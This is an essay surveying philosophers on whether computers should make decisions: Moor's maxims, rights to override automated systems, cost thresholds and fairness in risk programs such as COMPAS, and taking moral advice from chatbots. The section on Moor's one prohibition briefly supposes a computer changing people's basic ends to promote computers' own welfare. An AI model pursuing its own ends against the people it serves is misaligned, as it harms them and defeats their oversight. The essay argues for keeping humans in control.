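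Moor himself held a view close to the first of these claims. He and Robbins disagree about whether a machine's justifications can make up for the missing record. Suppose a chatbot gives an essay a C because it never answers the question. If a teacher reads the essay and agrees, the grade is justified, whatever went on inside the model. If she checks ten such grades and finds good reasons every time, she also has some evidence that the eleventh is justified, at least for an essay of the same sort. So Robbins goes too far. But the teacher has to be able to recognize a good reason, and two teachers who disagree about whether originality matters more than accuracy will judge the same justification differently. On a moral question, checking the machine's reasons may mostly measure how far its values agree with the examiner's.

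### Three maxims and their counterexamples

Moor considered three rules that might bar a computer from making some decisions even if it passes the test, and rejected each as a general rule.

**Computers should never make decisions that people want to make.** He saw the appeal of this rule, since a computer could competently decide which shoe you put on first in the morning, and your life would be worse for it. But he argued that if a computer's diagnoses and suggested treatments saved many more lives than human decisions did, there would be a powerful moral argument for letting it decide, even if people wanted to make those decisions themselves.

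Moor's counterexample works much better when the person who wants to decide is the doctor, whose enjoyment of diagnosis cannot outweigh a patient's life, than when it is the patient. A woman with cancer may prefer eight months at home to two years mostly in hospital, and a program's better knowledge of survival rates is no reason to take that choice away from her. Moor can agree, because she is ranking length of life against suffering, and he too would bar computers from setting priorities among basic values. His counterexample therefore refutes the maxim for choosing the best drug for a given purpose, but not for choosing the purpose.

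Kuflik described another sort of decision that people have reason to keep. His imaginary program Gift-Perfect stores information about the people you love, works out what would make your mother happy on her birthday, orders it and pays. Its presents may well be better than yours, but a present is also supposed to reflect some thought about the other person, and you haven't given her any. Making the program more accurate wouldn't change that, just as you gain nothing when a computer solves your crossword perfectly.

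Moor rejects the rule that computers should never make decisions that people can make more competently. He would give computers boring or dangerous work, such as certain factory jobs or prolonged space travel, even if they did it somewhat less competently. This is convincing for a machine that sorts bolts slightly worse than the worker it relieves, but less so when one person escapes the boredom and another suffers from the errors. A benefits clerk might hate checking whether letters have come back, but claimants would suffer from the program's mistakes. Kuflik also allowed less reliable computers to take over tedious work, provided their mistakes would not seriously affect life or health.

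**Computers should never make decisions that people cannot override.** Moor thought this the most reasonable of the three rules, but he challenged it with an imaginary case of computer-driven cars that are safest when nobody can take over. Not everyone would accept the example. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher John Ladd held that people must keep the ability to take back control wherever a computer error might be disastrous.

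Kuflik proposed a middle position. Suppose the computer flying a passenger jet is more reliable than any pilot, but is now heading straight into a mountain. It would be foolish not to intervene just because the computer is usually more reliable. A computer can be more reliable overall without being more reliable in every situation that people can recognise. He therefore distinguished an unlimited right to override from a "special-contingency" override, which skilled people may use only in certain clearly identifiable emergencies. Under the special-contingency override, a pilot could take over to avoid the mountain, but not because he thinks he could save 5 per cent of the fuel.

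Suppose drivers of the cars take over from the computer 10,000 times a year. In 9,900 cases the computer was driving well, and the takeovers cause 200 crashes. In the other 100 the computer has plainly failed and would crash, and the drivers prevent 90 of those crashes. There are then 210 crashes if drivers can always override the computer and 100 if they never can, so Moor is right that banning override can be better. But if drivers can take over only when the computer has plainly failed, there are 10 crashes.

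The last figure assumes that people recognise an obvious failure in time and don't imagine one because they are nervous. Kuflik suggested that two crew members should have to agree, each entering a personal code, and that operators need enough to do to stay alert. Neither suggestion helps someone alone in a car. Moor's counterexample therefore still holds where failures are too fast or too subtle for people to catch. He was less comfortable with computerised weapons. In his 1991 article he expected people to remain formally in charge of them, but asked "will we really be in charge?" when an exchange accelerates at computer speed.

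### The one prohibition

Moor concluded that we should judge computer decision making by asking, in each situation, whether it would promote our values and goals better than the alternative. This makes sense only if we already have the goals, so his one prohibition is that computers should never decide what our basic goals and values should be, or the priorities among them. His examples of such values are human life and happiness, less suffering, and the search for truth and understanding. By definition, there are no further goals by which to evaluate these. We also want computers to work for our ends, which is an obvious reason not to let them change those ends, for instance by promoting the welfare of computers at our expense.

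Moor's argument doesn't depend on competence. If no further standard exists for basic values, neither people nor computers can build up a good record at choosing them. Moor has to rely on the fact that the goals are *ours*, which is a reason for people to set them even if they do it badly. The prohibition still allows computers to argue for different values. If a computer produced a good argument that we care too little about the suffering of animals, people could read it and change their minds, but the computer couldn't make the change for them.

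Moor thought his ban would leave computers a wide range of decisions, because people rarely change their basic values. The philosopher Deborah Johnson reassesses his paper in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'* (2025). She argues that we cannot reserve the choice of values for people, because of the nature of values and the way they are intertwined in computer decision making.

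Moor's own example of cars makes this plausible. Whatever speed a car chooses when it passes a school, it balances the children's safety against the passengers' time. Since Moor held that computers should decide neither goals nor priorities, a strict reading of his prohibition would rule out the cars he used to refute the third maxim. Samuel's program avoided this problem because its only goal was winning, and the results of its games could be used to correct the weights in its formula. Driving has no comparable result that could be used to determine how many minutes of the passengers' time are worth a small risk to a child.

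Moor could reply that the car only applies a balance that people have chosen. That is true if an engineer typed in the speed limit. Kuflik similarly distinguished the fundamental decisions of designers and programmers from the computer's decisions, which only implement them. But Moor himself pointed out to Kuflik that programs can evolve beyond what their programmers wrote, so the original human decisions may not be very relevant. Kuflik answered that whoever built a program capable of this is still ultimately responsible for what follows. He is probably right about responsibility, but a company can be responsible for a balance that nobody in it chose. If a car learns to drive from millions of recorded journeys, its engineers may never have considered how it weighs a child's safety against arriving on time.

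Johnson's objection therefore shows that the prohibition doesn't separate one kind of decision from another. It does less to weaken the idea behind the prohibition, that computers should work for our ends. Even if people can't choose every trade-off in advance, they can still find out how fast the cars are passing schools and make them slow down.

### Who has to answer for the decision

Moor restricted his argument to computers that are not persons. Such a computer can cause an outcome, but it isn't legally or morally responsible for it. The responsibility stays with people, even after they install the machine. They have to keep asking what exactly the computer is competent at, how anyone has shown this, and why, given our basic goals and values, it is better than a person in this situation.

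He imagined a company spokesman announcing that a computer has decided there should be a 20 per cent layoff, when it has only worked out which 20 per cent of the staff have the least seniority. Asking what the computer is competent at shows that the announcement is misleading, because the computer has only been shown to sort employees by date. Managers decided that people would lose their jobs and that the newest would go first.

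Moor feared that strong pressures, such as economic incentives, would stop people from asking these questions. The money that New Zealand's ministry expects to save is one such incentive, though it is also a fair answer to part of the question of why a computer is better. Moor thought that neglecting the questions could dehumanise our lives, with computers making decisions that people should make, or the reverse.

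The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers* raises a different objection, that a computer's decisions differ in nature from a person's even when they are no worse. Someone harmed by a moral agent can say she has been wronged, and a computer is not a moral agent. But a mother whose payment stops can still say that the ministry wronged her. The objection is stronger when no person or institution accepts the decision as its own, and Moor, who gives the responsibility to "humans", does not say which ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the "problem of many hands": when many people have produced a system, it is hard to tell who is responsible for its errors, and they may blame one another. Johnson, in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making*, treats accountability as a social practice and criticises public debate for concentrating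 on algorithms and their opacity. If that is right, publishing the ministry's code would not by itself oblige anyone to answer the mother's letter.

### When handing over authority becomes abdication

Kuflik was more exact about what people have to keep, and distinguished six senses of "responsible". A computer can be responsible for an outcome by causing it, as a hurricane is responsible for felling an oak, or by having a function in a system, as the heart is responsible for pumping blood. Moral accountability takes much more, because an accountable agent can give reasons, consider objections and, if it has no good excuse, apologise and try to make amends. "Responsible" can also be praise for someone who takes such care, or refer to a person's assigned role. The sixth sense is oversight, which means reviewing how somebody or something else performs and stepping in if necessary. Kuflik concluded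 that accountable people can hand over a great deal of their work, but never all of the oversight.

A patient can rationally accept a diagnosis they could not have reached themselves, provided they have made a reasonably informed judgement that the doctor is an expert. They don't need to recheck every prescription, but they should leave if the doctor is drunk or prescribes sex with himself as a treatment. For Kuflik, an autonomous person doesn't have to deliberate constantly or do everything themselves, but they do stay alert to obvious signs that something has gone wrong and carry out a thorough review from time to time. Transferring authority to a computer on these terms is rational. It becomes abdication when people give up the option of reviewing the arrangement and revoking it.

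The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, shows what can happen when staff trust a machine too much. An operator in Texas corrected a mistyped command, and a software fault then caused the machine to give a 66-year-old patient a fatal overdose. He cried out in agony, but a technician denied that the machine could have burned him. Kuflik thought the staff should have been ready to believe the patient and shut the machine down, not that they should have given the radiation by hand.

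Some systems can fail without obvious signs. A patient can smell alcohol on a doctor's breath, but a benefits program that wrongly rejects three claims in a hundred looks just like one that works. Only the periodic review would catch the errors, and only if the reviewers look at rejected claims.

Kuflik took Moor's rejection of the third maxim as a challenge to this view, but doubted that he and Moor really disagreed, since Moor also gave people a continuing responsibility. The example of the cars supports his doubt, because a government could still take them off the road even if no passenger could touch the wheel. The two men differ more in their reasons. Moor's instrumental approach supports review because review serves our goals, so it would seem to count against reviews that reliably did more harm than good. Kuflik thought giving up review is incompatible with being a responsible agent,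 and he would have said the same about unconditional obedience to a human expert. This difference would seldom matter in practice because, as Kuflik pointed out, fallible people could hardly have sufficient reason to believe they had built an infallible machine.

He imagined machines that hope, love and care, and that always do what is just and kind. He admitted we might find it hard to know what to do with them. Perhaps, he suggested, a decent person's task is to live as honestly, justly and kindly as they can, rather than to bring about morally perfect deeds. Someone who simply obeyed the machines would be leaving that task to them.

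## Can a computer be kept to technical work and out of moral judgement?

Moor's ban on computers setting basic values and the restriction thesis both let computers calculate, so both need a way to separate calculating from valuing. Blay Whitby thought that programs already in use went beyond calculating, wherever the line was drawn. In his 2008 paper, he grouped programs that advise on patient care and benefit entitlement with those that give doctors ethical advice. He thought all of them brought AI into areas that plainly include moral judgement.

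Whitby also asked under what circumstances, if any, people would accept a moral judgement from a machine, rather than whether machines can judge morally. Alan Turing had made a similar change in 1950, when he replaced the question "can machines think?" with a test of whether a machine could pass for a person in typed conversation. Whitby argued that such circumstances exist, which makes the practical problems urgent.

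The fact that people accept a judgement doesn't show that they *should*, and Whitby likewise warned against concluding that it is good for computers to make such decisions just because they already do. For simplicity, he also set aside the fact that people rarely choose freely whose moral judgements to accept. That fact matters a great deal for a benefit claimant, who may "accept" the program's verdict only in the sense that she has to live on what it pays her.

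Whitby's *On Computable Morality* asked whether research in this area should be controlled or banned on ethical grounds, and suggested that some technical approaches may be acceptable and others not. A ban would need to specify which programs it covers. If working out benefit entitlement is moral judgement, the ban would cover a great deal of ordinary office software. A defender of restricting computers to technical work will say that Whitby is wrong to call this moral judgement, because the benefits program only applies rules. The fairest test of this defence is a program that looks as technical as possible, one that only estimates a probability.

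### From a probability to a decision

Suppose a child-protection office has a program that reads the file on each reported family and estimates the probability that a child is being abused. The office can then investigate or close the file. If it investigates a family where nothing is wrong, it makes a false positive, with cost C_FP. If it closes the file on a child who is being abused, it makes a false negative, with cost C_FN. These costs can be money, but they can also be wasted time or the severity of an illness, as Elkan (2001) notes in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, which sets out the mathematics.

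Let p be the estimated probability of abuse, and assume that correct decisions cost nothing. An investigation is needless with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Closing the file misses a real case with probability p, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. Investigating is better when

(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

Adding p × C_FP to both sides gives C_FP < p × (C_FP + C_FN), so the office should investigate when

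p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If missing an abused child is nine times as bad as investigating an innocent family, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 0.1. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it is 0.5. A family with an estimated probability of 0.2 gets a visit under the first threshold and hears nothing under the second, although the program has made exactly the same calculation about them. (Correct decisions do have costs, since a justified investigation may put a child in foster care. Elkan's full formula handles this by replacing the cost of each error with the difference between that cost and the cost of the right decision in the same case.)

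The philosopher Richard Rudner had made the same point about scientists in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). We demand much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects, because a mistake about the drug would be much worse. He argued that because evidence is never complete, anyone who accepts a hypothesis has made a value judgement about how much evidence is enough.

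An office that asks engineers for the most accurate program they can build is still making a moral judgement, even if it never discusses how bad each kind of error is, because accuracy counts a missed case of abuse and a needless visit as equally bad. Standard learning methods aim for accuracy, and Elkan points out that they therefore implicitly use a threshold of 0.5. If only 3 in 100 reported families are abusive, a program that closes every file is 97 per cent accurate. In practice, C4.5, a well-known method for learning decision trees, often puts every case in the common category when the other category is rare.

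The cost ratio can also be hard to find. Engineers sometimes leave the threshold at 0.5 and change the training examples instead. Removing eight of every nine harmless families from the examples in principle has the same effect as lowering the threshold to 0.1, by a theorem of Elkan's. An inspector who read only the code would see 0.5 and could easily conclude that the office considered the two mistakes equally bad.

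Experts disagree widely about how much worse it is to miss a future reoffender than to wrongly label somebody high risk. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites estimates ranging from 2.6 to more than 15 times as bad. At a ratio of 2.6, defendants should be labelled high risk if their chance of reoffending is above about 28 per cent, and at a ratio of 15 the threshold falls to about 6 per cent. A defendant with a 15 per cent chance of reoffending would be low risk at the first ratio and high risk at the second, and more accurate predictions wouldn't settle which label to use.

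### Two ways to be fair

Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, an American program by the company Northpointe that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica examined its scores in Broward County, Florida, and found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to have been rated high-risk as white defendants who did not. Northpointe replied that the ratings were equally reliable for both groups, since black and white defendants rated high-risk reoffended at similar rates.

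Chouldechova showed that both claims were correct and that, given how often each group reoffended, the second made some imbalance in the errors unavoidable. Her proof uses four quantities, each measured within one group of defendants:

- p, the base rate, is now the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of those rated high risk who reoffend.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the program rates high risk.
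- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the program rates low risk.

These are related by the identity

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups reoffend at different rates, a program can be equally accurate for both on some measures and still wrongly flag a larger share of one group. Suppose it rates two groups of 600 defendants. In both, 60 per cent of the people it rates high risk reoffend (a PPV of 0.6), and it misses 30 per cent of those who reoffend (an FNR of 0.3). In the first group, 300 people reoffend, and the program rates 210 of them high risk. Those 210 are 60 per cent of everyone rated high risk, so the program also wrongly flags 140 of the 300 who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of about 47 per cent. In the second group, 180 people reoffend. The program correctly flags 126 of them and wrongly flags 84 of the 420 who do not reoffend,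 a false positive rate of 20 per cent.

So a person who will commit no further crime is more than twice as likely to be rated high risk in the first group as in the second, even though the rating is equally reliable in both. In the Broward County data, the base rates were 51 per cent for black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. A better program can't avoid the conflict unless it never rates anyone high risk by mistake. The same is true of a human judge, because the identity holds for any method of sorting people into high and low risk, so the conflict is not a reason to prefer judges to computers.

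The office could equalise the false positive rates by bringing the first group's down to 20 per cent, but to keep PPV at 0.6, the program would then have to miss 210 of that group's 300 reoffenders. Chouldechova found a similar result in the real data, where matching the rates this way would mean missing around 70 per cent of black reoffenders. If the program instead had a false positive rate of 20 per cent and a false negative rate of 30 per cent in both groups, 78 per cent of those rated high risk in the first group would reoffend, but only 60 per cent in the second. Chouldechova thinks that giving up equal reliability in this way may be preferable, at least in some cases. One way to do it is to use a different cut-off for each group, so that two defendants with the same score could get different ratings.

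Mathematicians can prove which combinations of fairness measures are possible, but not whose complaint matters most. A defendant who would never have reoffended has reason to want equal false positive rates. A defendant in the second group can object if his high-risk rating rests on weaker evidence than other people's. Future victims will care most about the reoffenders the program misses. Choosing a fairness measure means ranking these complaints, which is why Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

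The right ranking also depends on what happens to people after they are rated. In one of Chouldechova's hypothetical policies, people rated high-risk get the longest sentence permitted and people rated low-risk get the shortest. If the range is four to six years, the average prison sentences of non-reoffenders in my two imaginary groups would differ by 2 × (0.47 − 0.20) years, or about six and a half months.

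Elsewhere, people rated high-risk get extra help to stay out of trouble. A false positive then gives somebody help they didn't need, and the people with most reason to complain are those the program missed. The same error rate can therefore cause only minor waste here, even if it would be a serious injustice in the first setting.

### Setting the values openly

The best reply for a defender of the restriction thesis is that people should choose the cost ratio and the fairness measure themselves, in public, and leave only the calculation to the computer. A legislature could debate how much worse it is to miss an abused child than to investigate an innocent family, settle on nine to one, and publish the figure. The program would then estimate the probability of abuse at 0.2, and officials would follow the law in deciding how to respond.

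*Should we take moral advice from our computers?* (Ghanem, 2016) proposes that computers and people split the work of moral advice. Computers would draw conclusions from large amounts of data on complicated matters such as environmental policy, and people would decide which course of action is preferable.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey had defended a similar division for science. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), he imagined a batch of polio vaccine that is probably free of live virus. A doctor may want to give it to children, and a vet may want to give it to pet monkeys. If a scientist declares the batch safe or unsafe, the verdict can't suit both of them, because a mistake would be much worse for the children. Jeffrey concluded that the scientist should tell both of them the probability that the batch is free of live virus and let each decide whether to use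 it.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. To announce that the probability is 0.2, he argued, is to accept the hypothesis that it is 0.2, and accepting a hypothesis takes a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists have no business accepting hypotheses about probabilities either, though he conceded that his view faced great difficulties, perhaps fatal ones. (Physics textbooks, for example, state Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability to them.)

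As Rudner's objection implies, somebody has to judge whether a program's estimates are good enough to use, and a program that assesses families needs more testing than one that inspects belt buckles. A person can make that judgement, so the restriction thesis can be kept in a modified form. Estimating the risk to a child involves both technical and moral choices, so the modified thesis requires people to make the moral choices within each task, rather than separating technical tasks from moral ones.

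A program can be designed to keep the value judgement separate from the technical work. Elkan recommends letting the program learn probabilities from the training examples as they are, then applying the costs of errors explicitly, rather than adjusting the examples to reflect those costs. Anyone can then find the cost ratio and change it. This is arguably an improvement on a social worker who decides by instinct, whose decisions also imply a ratio, but one that nobody can see. A parents' group can campaign against a stated ratio of nine to one much more easily than against an instinct. Rudner thought that making value judgements "intuitively, unconsciously, haphazardly" left part of science out of control, and he wanted scientists to be precise about them instead.

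### Vague goals

The reply works less well when nobody can say exactly what errors are being weighed. A "missed case" might be a toddler with broken bones or a ten-year-old who goes to school without breakfast, and no single ratio suits both. The office could set a separate ratio for each kind of harm, but it would have to decide what the kinds are, and a file with little information may not show which kind a case involves.

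People can also fail to notice that they are making a moral choice. In *Machine Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson describe a demonstration video of a simple robot that gives reminders. It asks the woman in its care whether she has taken her medication, tells her to show it the empty pillbox, and lectures her on how important the medicine is. A relative watches over the internet, and nothing in the video suggests that the woman knows. Designing even this seemingly technical reminder system involves deciding how far to press a competent adult and how much privacy she may keep. People have to notice these value judgements before they can make them openly.

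Anderson and Anderson quote a warning from Britain's Royal Academy of Engineering against leaving ethical issues to programmers, "either implicitly or explicitly". Susan Leigh Anderson adds that machines should not act autonomously where people disagree about the right behaviour. Her rule is sensible for a robot that might withhold treatment, but taken literally it would also rule out the pill reminder, since families disagree about how much to supervise an elderly parent.

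A current version of the restriction thesis holds that machines should be safe but not moral. In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan attribute this view to Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins, and read it as permitting machines like a cash dispenser, which its designers programmed to hand out the right sum, but not machines that reason about ethics for themselves. Formosa and Ryan object that the permitted machines can't adjust to new moral situations. They accept that people disagree about ethics, but point out that medicine and war already have broadly supported principles that designers could use.

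Their objection is strongest for machines that meet unexpected situations, which a cash dispenser rarely does. But "safe" isn't a purely technical goal. A robot that stops after one reminder protects the woman's independence, while one that keeps reminding her may protect her heart. Designers who aim only for safety still have to decide which danger matters more.

### Records of past judgements

Even with a clear goal and a published cost ratio, a program must still estimate the probability of abuse from records that people made. For example, suppose 15 per cent of reported families are abusive in each of two districts. Social workers visit often in the poorer district and discover 80 per cent of the abuse, while in the richer one they discover 40 per cent. The records show abuse in 12 per cent of reported families in the poorer district and 6 per cent in the richer one. A program that learns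 from these records will rate otherwise identical families at 0.12 and 0.06. With the threshold at 0.1, the office will investigate only the family in the poorer district, although the true risk is the same for both and everyone agreed on the nine-to-one cost ratio.

COMPAS has the same weakness. Chouldechova's data show which defendants the authorities caught reoffending, and many offenders are never caught. According to FBI figures she cites, American police cleared 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes. If police catch offenders in one group more often than in another, a program can pass a fairness test on these data and still be unfair.

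The office could get better evidence by visiting a random sample of families in both districts and estimating how much abuse its records miss. But that would mean investigating families nobody has particular reason to suspect, and people would have to decide whether the knowledge justifies the intrusion, which is another moral question. They can still decide this openly, but only if somebody has noticed that the records are skewed.

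In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson argues that engineers cannot justify all of a learning program's assumptions without appealing to social or ethical values. The program needs such assumptions, for instance about which past cases a new one resembles, because data alone never determine what to conclude about a new case. In one of her examples, a sleeping drug was approved after trials that ignored differences between men's and women's metabolism, and women took doses that were too high as a result. Treating all patients alike had looked like ordinary scientific simplicity. Johnson allows that engineers might still keep values out of one step, updating probabilities on fixed evidence, but thinks a program confined to this step would be of very limited use.

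Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning*, a preprint from December 2025, thinks some of these arguments are too hasty, because engineers often have good reasons for preferring one learning method to another that concern only how well it learns. But he agrees that putting those reasons into practice inevitably brings in other value judgements. For the child-protection office, it matters more that somebody can find and correct the value judgements than that any step is perfectly free of them. The sleeping drug is a fairly hopeful case, because once people knew about the difference between men and women, they could change the dose.

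### Open questions

A chatbot is harder to fit into this division of labour. Someone who asks it whether she ought to give up her job to look after her father hasn't said how much weight each outcome should get, and no legislature has decided that for her. If the chatbot answers yes or no, the weighting has in effect come from its training.

Delphi, an experimental program that answers open moral questions, shows where such weights can come from. In a passage quoted in Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?*, its researchers concede that its data mainly reflect the English-speaking cultures of the United States in this century. Nautilus also points out that "accuracy" for such a program may just mean reproducing human moral opinion. A high score would then show that Delphi agrees with the people behind its data, even if they had given little thought to a daughter's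 duties.

Developers could make the chatbot follow Ghanem's division. It would estimate what she would lose in salary and pension and what paid care would cost, ask how much each thing matters to her, and leave the decision to her. For somebody who knows her own priorities, this may be better than a verdict. But many people ask such questions because they don't know how to weigh a parent's wishes against their own. The chatbot also has to choose which consequences to mention, and a list that begins with her pension will probably push her toward a different decision than one that begins with her father's loneliness.

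Refusing all questions with "ought" in them wouldn't solve the problem. A user might instead ask a chatbot whether it is safe to leave her father alone for the weekend, which is only partly a question of fact. Suppose the chance of a serious fall is 1 in 200. The chatbot can just report that figure, but if it says "yes, that's safe", it has also judged that 1 in 200 is low enough. A rule strict enough to forbid that answer would also stop it from telling anyone that day-old milk is safe to drink.

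## Is it wrong to take moral advice from a machine?

Even if a chatbot's moral advice were usually right, there might still be something wrong with a person who simply followed it. Philosophers argued about this in the case of human advisers before chatbots could give such advice. If a physicist tells you that protons contain quarks, you can believe it without understanding the physics, and nobody will think less of you. For comparison, the Oxford philosopher Alison Hills describes Eleanor in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). Eleanor has always enjoyed meat but has recently realised that eating it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a friend who is usually reliable, and takes the friend's word that eating meat is wrong.

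This is moral deference, which means believing that something is right or wrong because an adviser says so, rather than because one sees the reasons. Philosophers call what the adviser says "moral testimony". If there are moral truths and the friend knows one of them, Eleanor has learned something important with very little effort, so it is puzzling that her behaviour seems odd.

Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, replaced the friend with Google Morals, an imaginary phone app that answers moral questions as easily as Google Maps finds a restaurant. We know the app is reliable, but Howell thought there would still be something wrong with people who simply deferred to it, so the trouble can't just be that good advisers are hard to identify. He didn't think the trouble was fear of manipulation either. A man with amnesia who discovers that he used to believe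 his wife's name was Lanie should probably trust his former self. But it seems strange for him to readopt the belief that abortion is wrong because he discovers he used to hold it, even though nobody is trying to manipulate him.

Howell thinks how troubling moral deference is depends on what a person defers about. Suppose Ruth has promised to sell her laptop to her uncle for £300, and then a colleague offers her £450. She asks a chatbot whether she may sell it to the colleague. If she relies on the chatbot only to find out whether her uncle could easily buy a similar laptop elsewhere, she is deferring about a fact, which Howell finds unproblematic. She might instead explain that she cares about keeping her word and about paying her rent, and ask which matters more here. Howell calls this derivative deference, because the answer rests on values she already has, and he finds it somewhat troubling.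 He is most troubled by foundational deference, in which Ruth would ask whether promises matter at all and adopt whatever answer the chatbot gave.

### What a person who defers is missing

Hills's explanation is that Eleanor has gained knowledge without understanding. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, sets out what understanding requires. Let p be the claim that Ruth should sell the laptop to her uncle, and let q be the reason, say that he is counting on it. Ruth understands why p if she believes p, believes that q is the reason, and in the right circumstances can do the following:

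- follow somebody else's explanation of why p, and explain it in her own words;
- conclude p from the information that q, and give q as the explanation when she is told p;
- draw a similar conclusion from a similar reason, and explain the similar conclusion when she is told it.

If the chatbot only tells Ruth to sell the laptop to her uncle, she may be unable to do any of this. When he mentions he has bought another computer, she won't know whether the promise still binds her and will have to ask again.

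Hills values understanding partly because it helps people judge new cases correctly. She also thinks that an action has moral worth only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right. On her view, a shopkeeper who gives the correct change merely because somebody told him to has acted rightly, but his action has no moral worth, even if he means well. Howell disagrees, arguing that someone who learns from a priest that lying is wrong can afterwards tell the truth because lying is wrong, without the priest being part of the motive. He is right about the priest, but Hills also wants the person to respond to whatever *makes* lying wrong, for instance that other people rely on what we say, and being told only that lying is wrong doesn't supply that reason.

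Unlike Google Morals, a chatbot usually gives reasons with its verdict. In Howell's sense, whether someone is deferring depends on what sustains their belief. If Ruth asks for advice, sees the point about her uncle, and would now hold the belief without the chatbot, she is no longer deferring. Hills's objection therefore applies mainly to people who skip to the verdict. But Hills compares understanding to knowing how to do something, which people seldom learn by being told, so her objection also applies to some who read the whole answer.

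Howell doesn't think understanding is the main thing missing. He imagines Urkel, who has mastered moral theory but has no moral intuitions. Urkel asks Google Morals a few basic questions, such as whether causing unnecessary pain is bad, and can then explain and defend everything that follows from the answers. Howell also imagines Ursula, who has no theories and explains herself badly but reliably does the right thing and feels appropriately about it. By Hills's test only Urkel understands, yet most of us would rather have Ursula as a neighbour.

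Howell thinks Urkel lacks virtue, by which he means a stable disposition to act, feel and believe in ways that belong together. Learning from an app that suffering is bad and remaining unmoved by it is much worse than learning from an expert that Verdi's *Aida* is a great opera and not caring to hear it. Howell faults the person, not the act of deferring. His character Gary distrusts his own moral judgement, so he looks up every question and follows the app's answer. Gary does the right thing, and he deserves credit for wanting to. But when he returns a lost wallet, he does so because he is good at looking things up, and any honesty he may have plays no part.

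Hills replies that other ways of forming moral beliefs have the same defects. You might "just see" that helping the needy is right but not care much about it, or have an intuition about stem cell research that is unconnected to your other beliefs. Trusting a reliable adviser could also be the first step towards a more integrated set of beliefs. This seems right about a single occasion. Ruth can defer once about the laptop without doing much harm to her character. Howell's account is more convincing about Gary, who defers every time and so never goes on to integrate his beliefs.

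### The case for deferring

*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) argues that there is no general problem with moral deference, and that philosophers think there is because they start from peculiar examples. In one of the ordinary examples Sliwa starts from instead, Tom and Sara are planning a wedding. Sara's parents have less money than Tom's and have offered less than half the cost. The couple aren't sure whether it would be fair to ask Tom's parents for more, so they ask a friend whose judgement they trust. In another, a journalist about to visit a dangerous area can't decide whether avoiding her family's questions would amount to lying, so she also asks a friend.

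Nobody finds these people disturbing, and Sliwa thinks they have good reasons to take advice. One is the risk of bias, since Tom and Sara will save money if it is fair to ask. Another is that the adviser may be more skilled. Recognising unfairness may be like reading an X-ray, in that people who have seen many cases notice what others miss, and somebody who grew up with several siblings has seen many cases. A doctor who asks a colleague to check her reading of a friend's X-ray relies on the colleague's word for the same two reasons.

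Sliwa then explains why the examples seem peculiar without blaming deference. Eleanor's question is so controversial that she has little reason to think her friend knows the answer. In another example, a man beside a lake phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin an expensive suit to save a drowning child. It troubles us that he needs to ask, but given his ignorance, we should be glad that he can.

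Ruth has one of Sliwa's reasons for seeking advice. She stands to gain £150 if breaking the promise is acceptable, so she should be suspicious of her own feeling that her uncle won't mind. The chatbot gains nothing either way. But it has only Ruth's version of the story. If she types that she "sort of mentioned" selling the laptop to her uncle, her bias has already affected the answer. A friend who knows the family might ask what exactly she told him.

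*A defense of moral deference* (Enoch, 2014) argues that deferring to a moral expert is sometimes a duty, because we must minimise our risk of acting wrongly, at least when all else is equal. Suppose Ruth would judge cases like this one correctly 70 per cent of the time and an adviser would do so 90 per cent of the time. If she relies on her own judgement instead of the adviser's, she triples the risk of wronging her uncle, from 10 to 30 per cent, and he might reasonably ask why he should bear that extra risk for the sake of her moral development.

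Enoch still agrees that deference seems fishy, and he explains this in terms of emotions. We want people to care about the particular things that make an act right or wrong, such as an uncle's disappointment, and not just about "doing what is right" in the abstract. Someone who defers may care only about the latter. This is close to Howell's view, and the two philosophers disagree less than their titles suggest. Deferring can be the best thing Ruth can do even if her need to defer shows that she lacks something. Hills also accepts that people with poor judgement should sometimes find someone to tell them what to do.

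In *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, Davia and Palmira offer a simpler explanation. They suggest that moral deference looks suspicious because it resembles deferring to somebody no better placed to judge than we are. If they are right, deferring should seem less odd as advisers improve, and deferring to one with a very good record would eventually seem no stranger than deferring to a physicist. Howell's example counts against this, since he stipulated that Google Morals was reliable and it still seemed wrong to depend on it. But nobody has ever used such an app, so it is hard to know how much weight to give this reaction, and people may not really have believed that it was reliable.

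### Whose dilemma is it?

The argument so far would apply equally to a wise neighbour and a computer, but Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, thinks the computer is a special case. In *Why machines cannot be moral* (2021), he imagines that Adam's father, Zack, is in a coma after a car accident. If Adam tells the doctors to stop treatment, Zack will probably die and his organs could save three people. If they continue, Zack will probably live another ten years in worse health. Zack is a utilitarian who has argued throughout his career for doing what is best for the greatest number, though he hasn't always lived that way. Adam can't decide, so he consults an app, trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, that accurately reproduces the advice of an expert panel. He does what it suggests and sleeps well that night.

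Sparrow calls this a caricature of moral reasoning and contrasts Adam with Charles, whose car is making a funny noise. Charles asks an engineer at a good garage and follows the advice without another thought. If the engineer is wrong, Charles can tell himself that he acted sensibly. Adam can't take the same comfort in having used the best app available, because any remorse he feels will be about what *he* did to his father.

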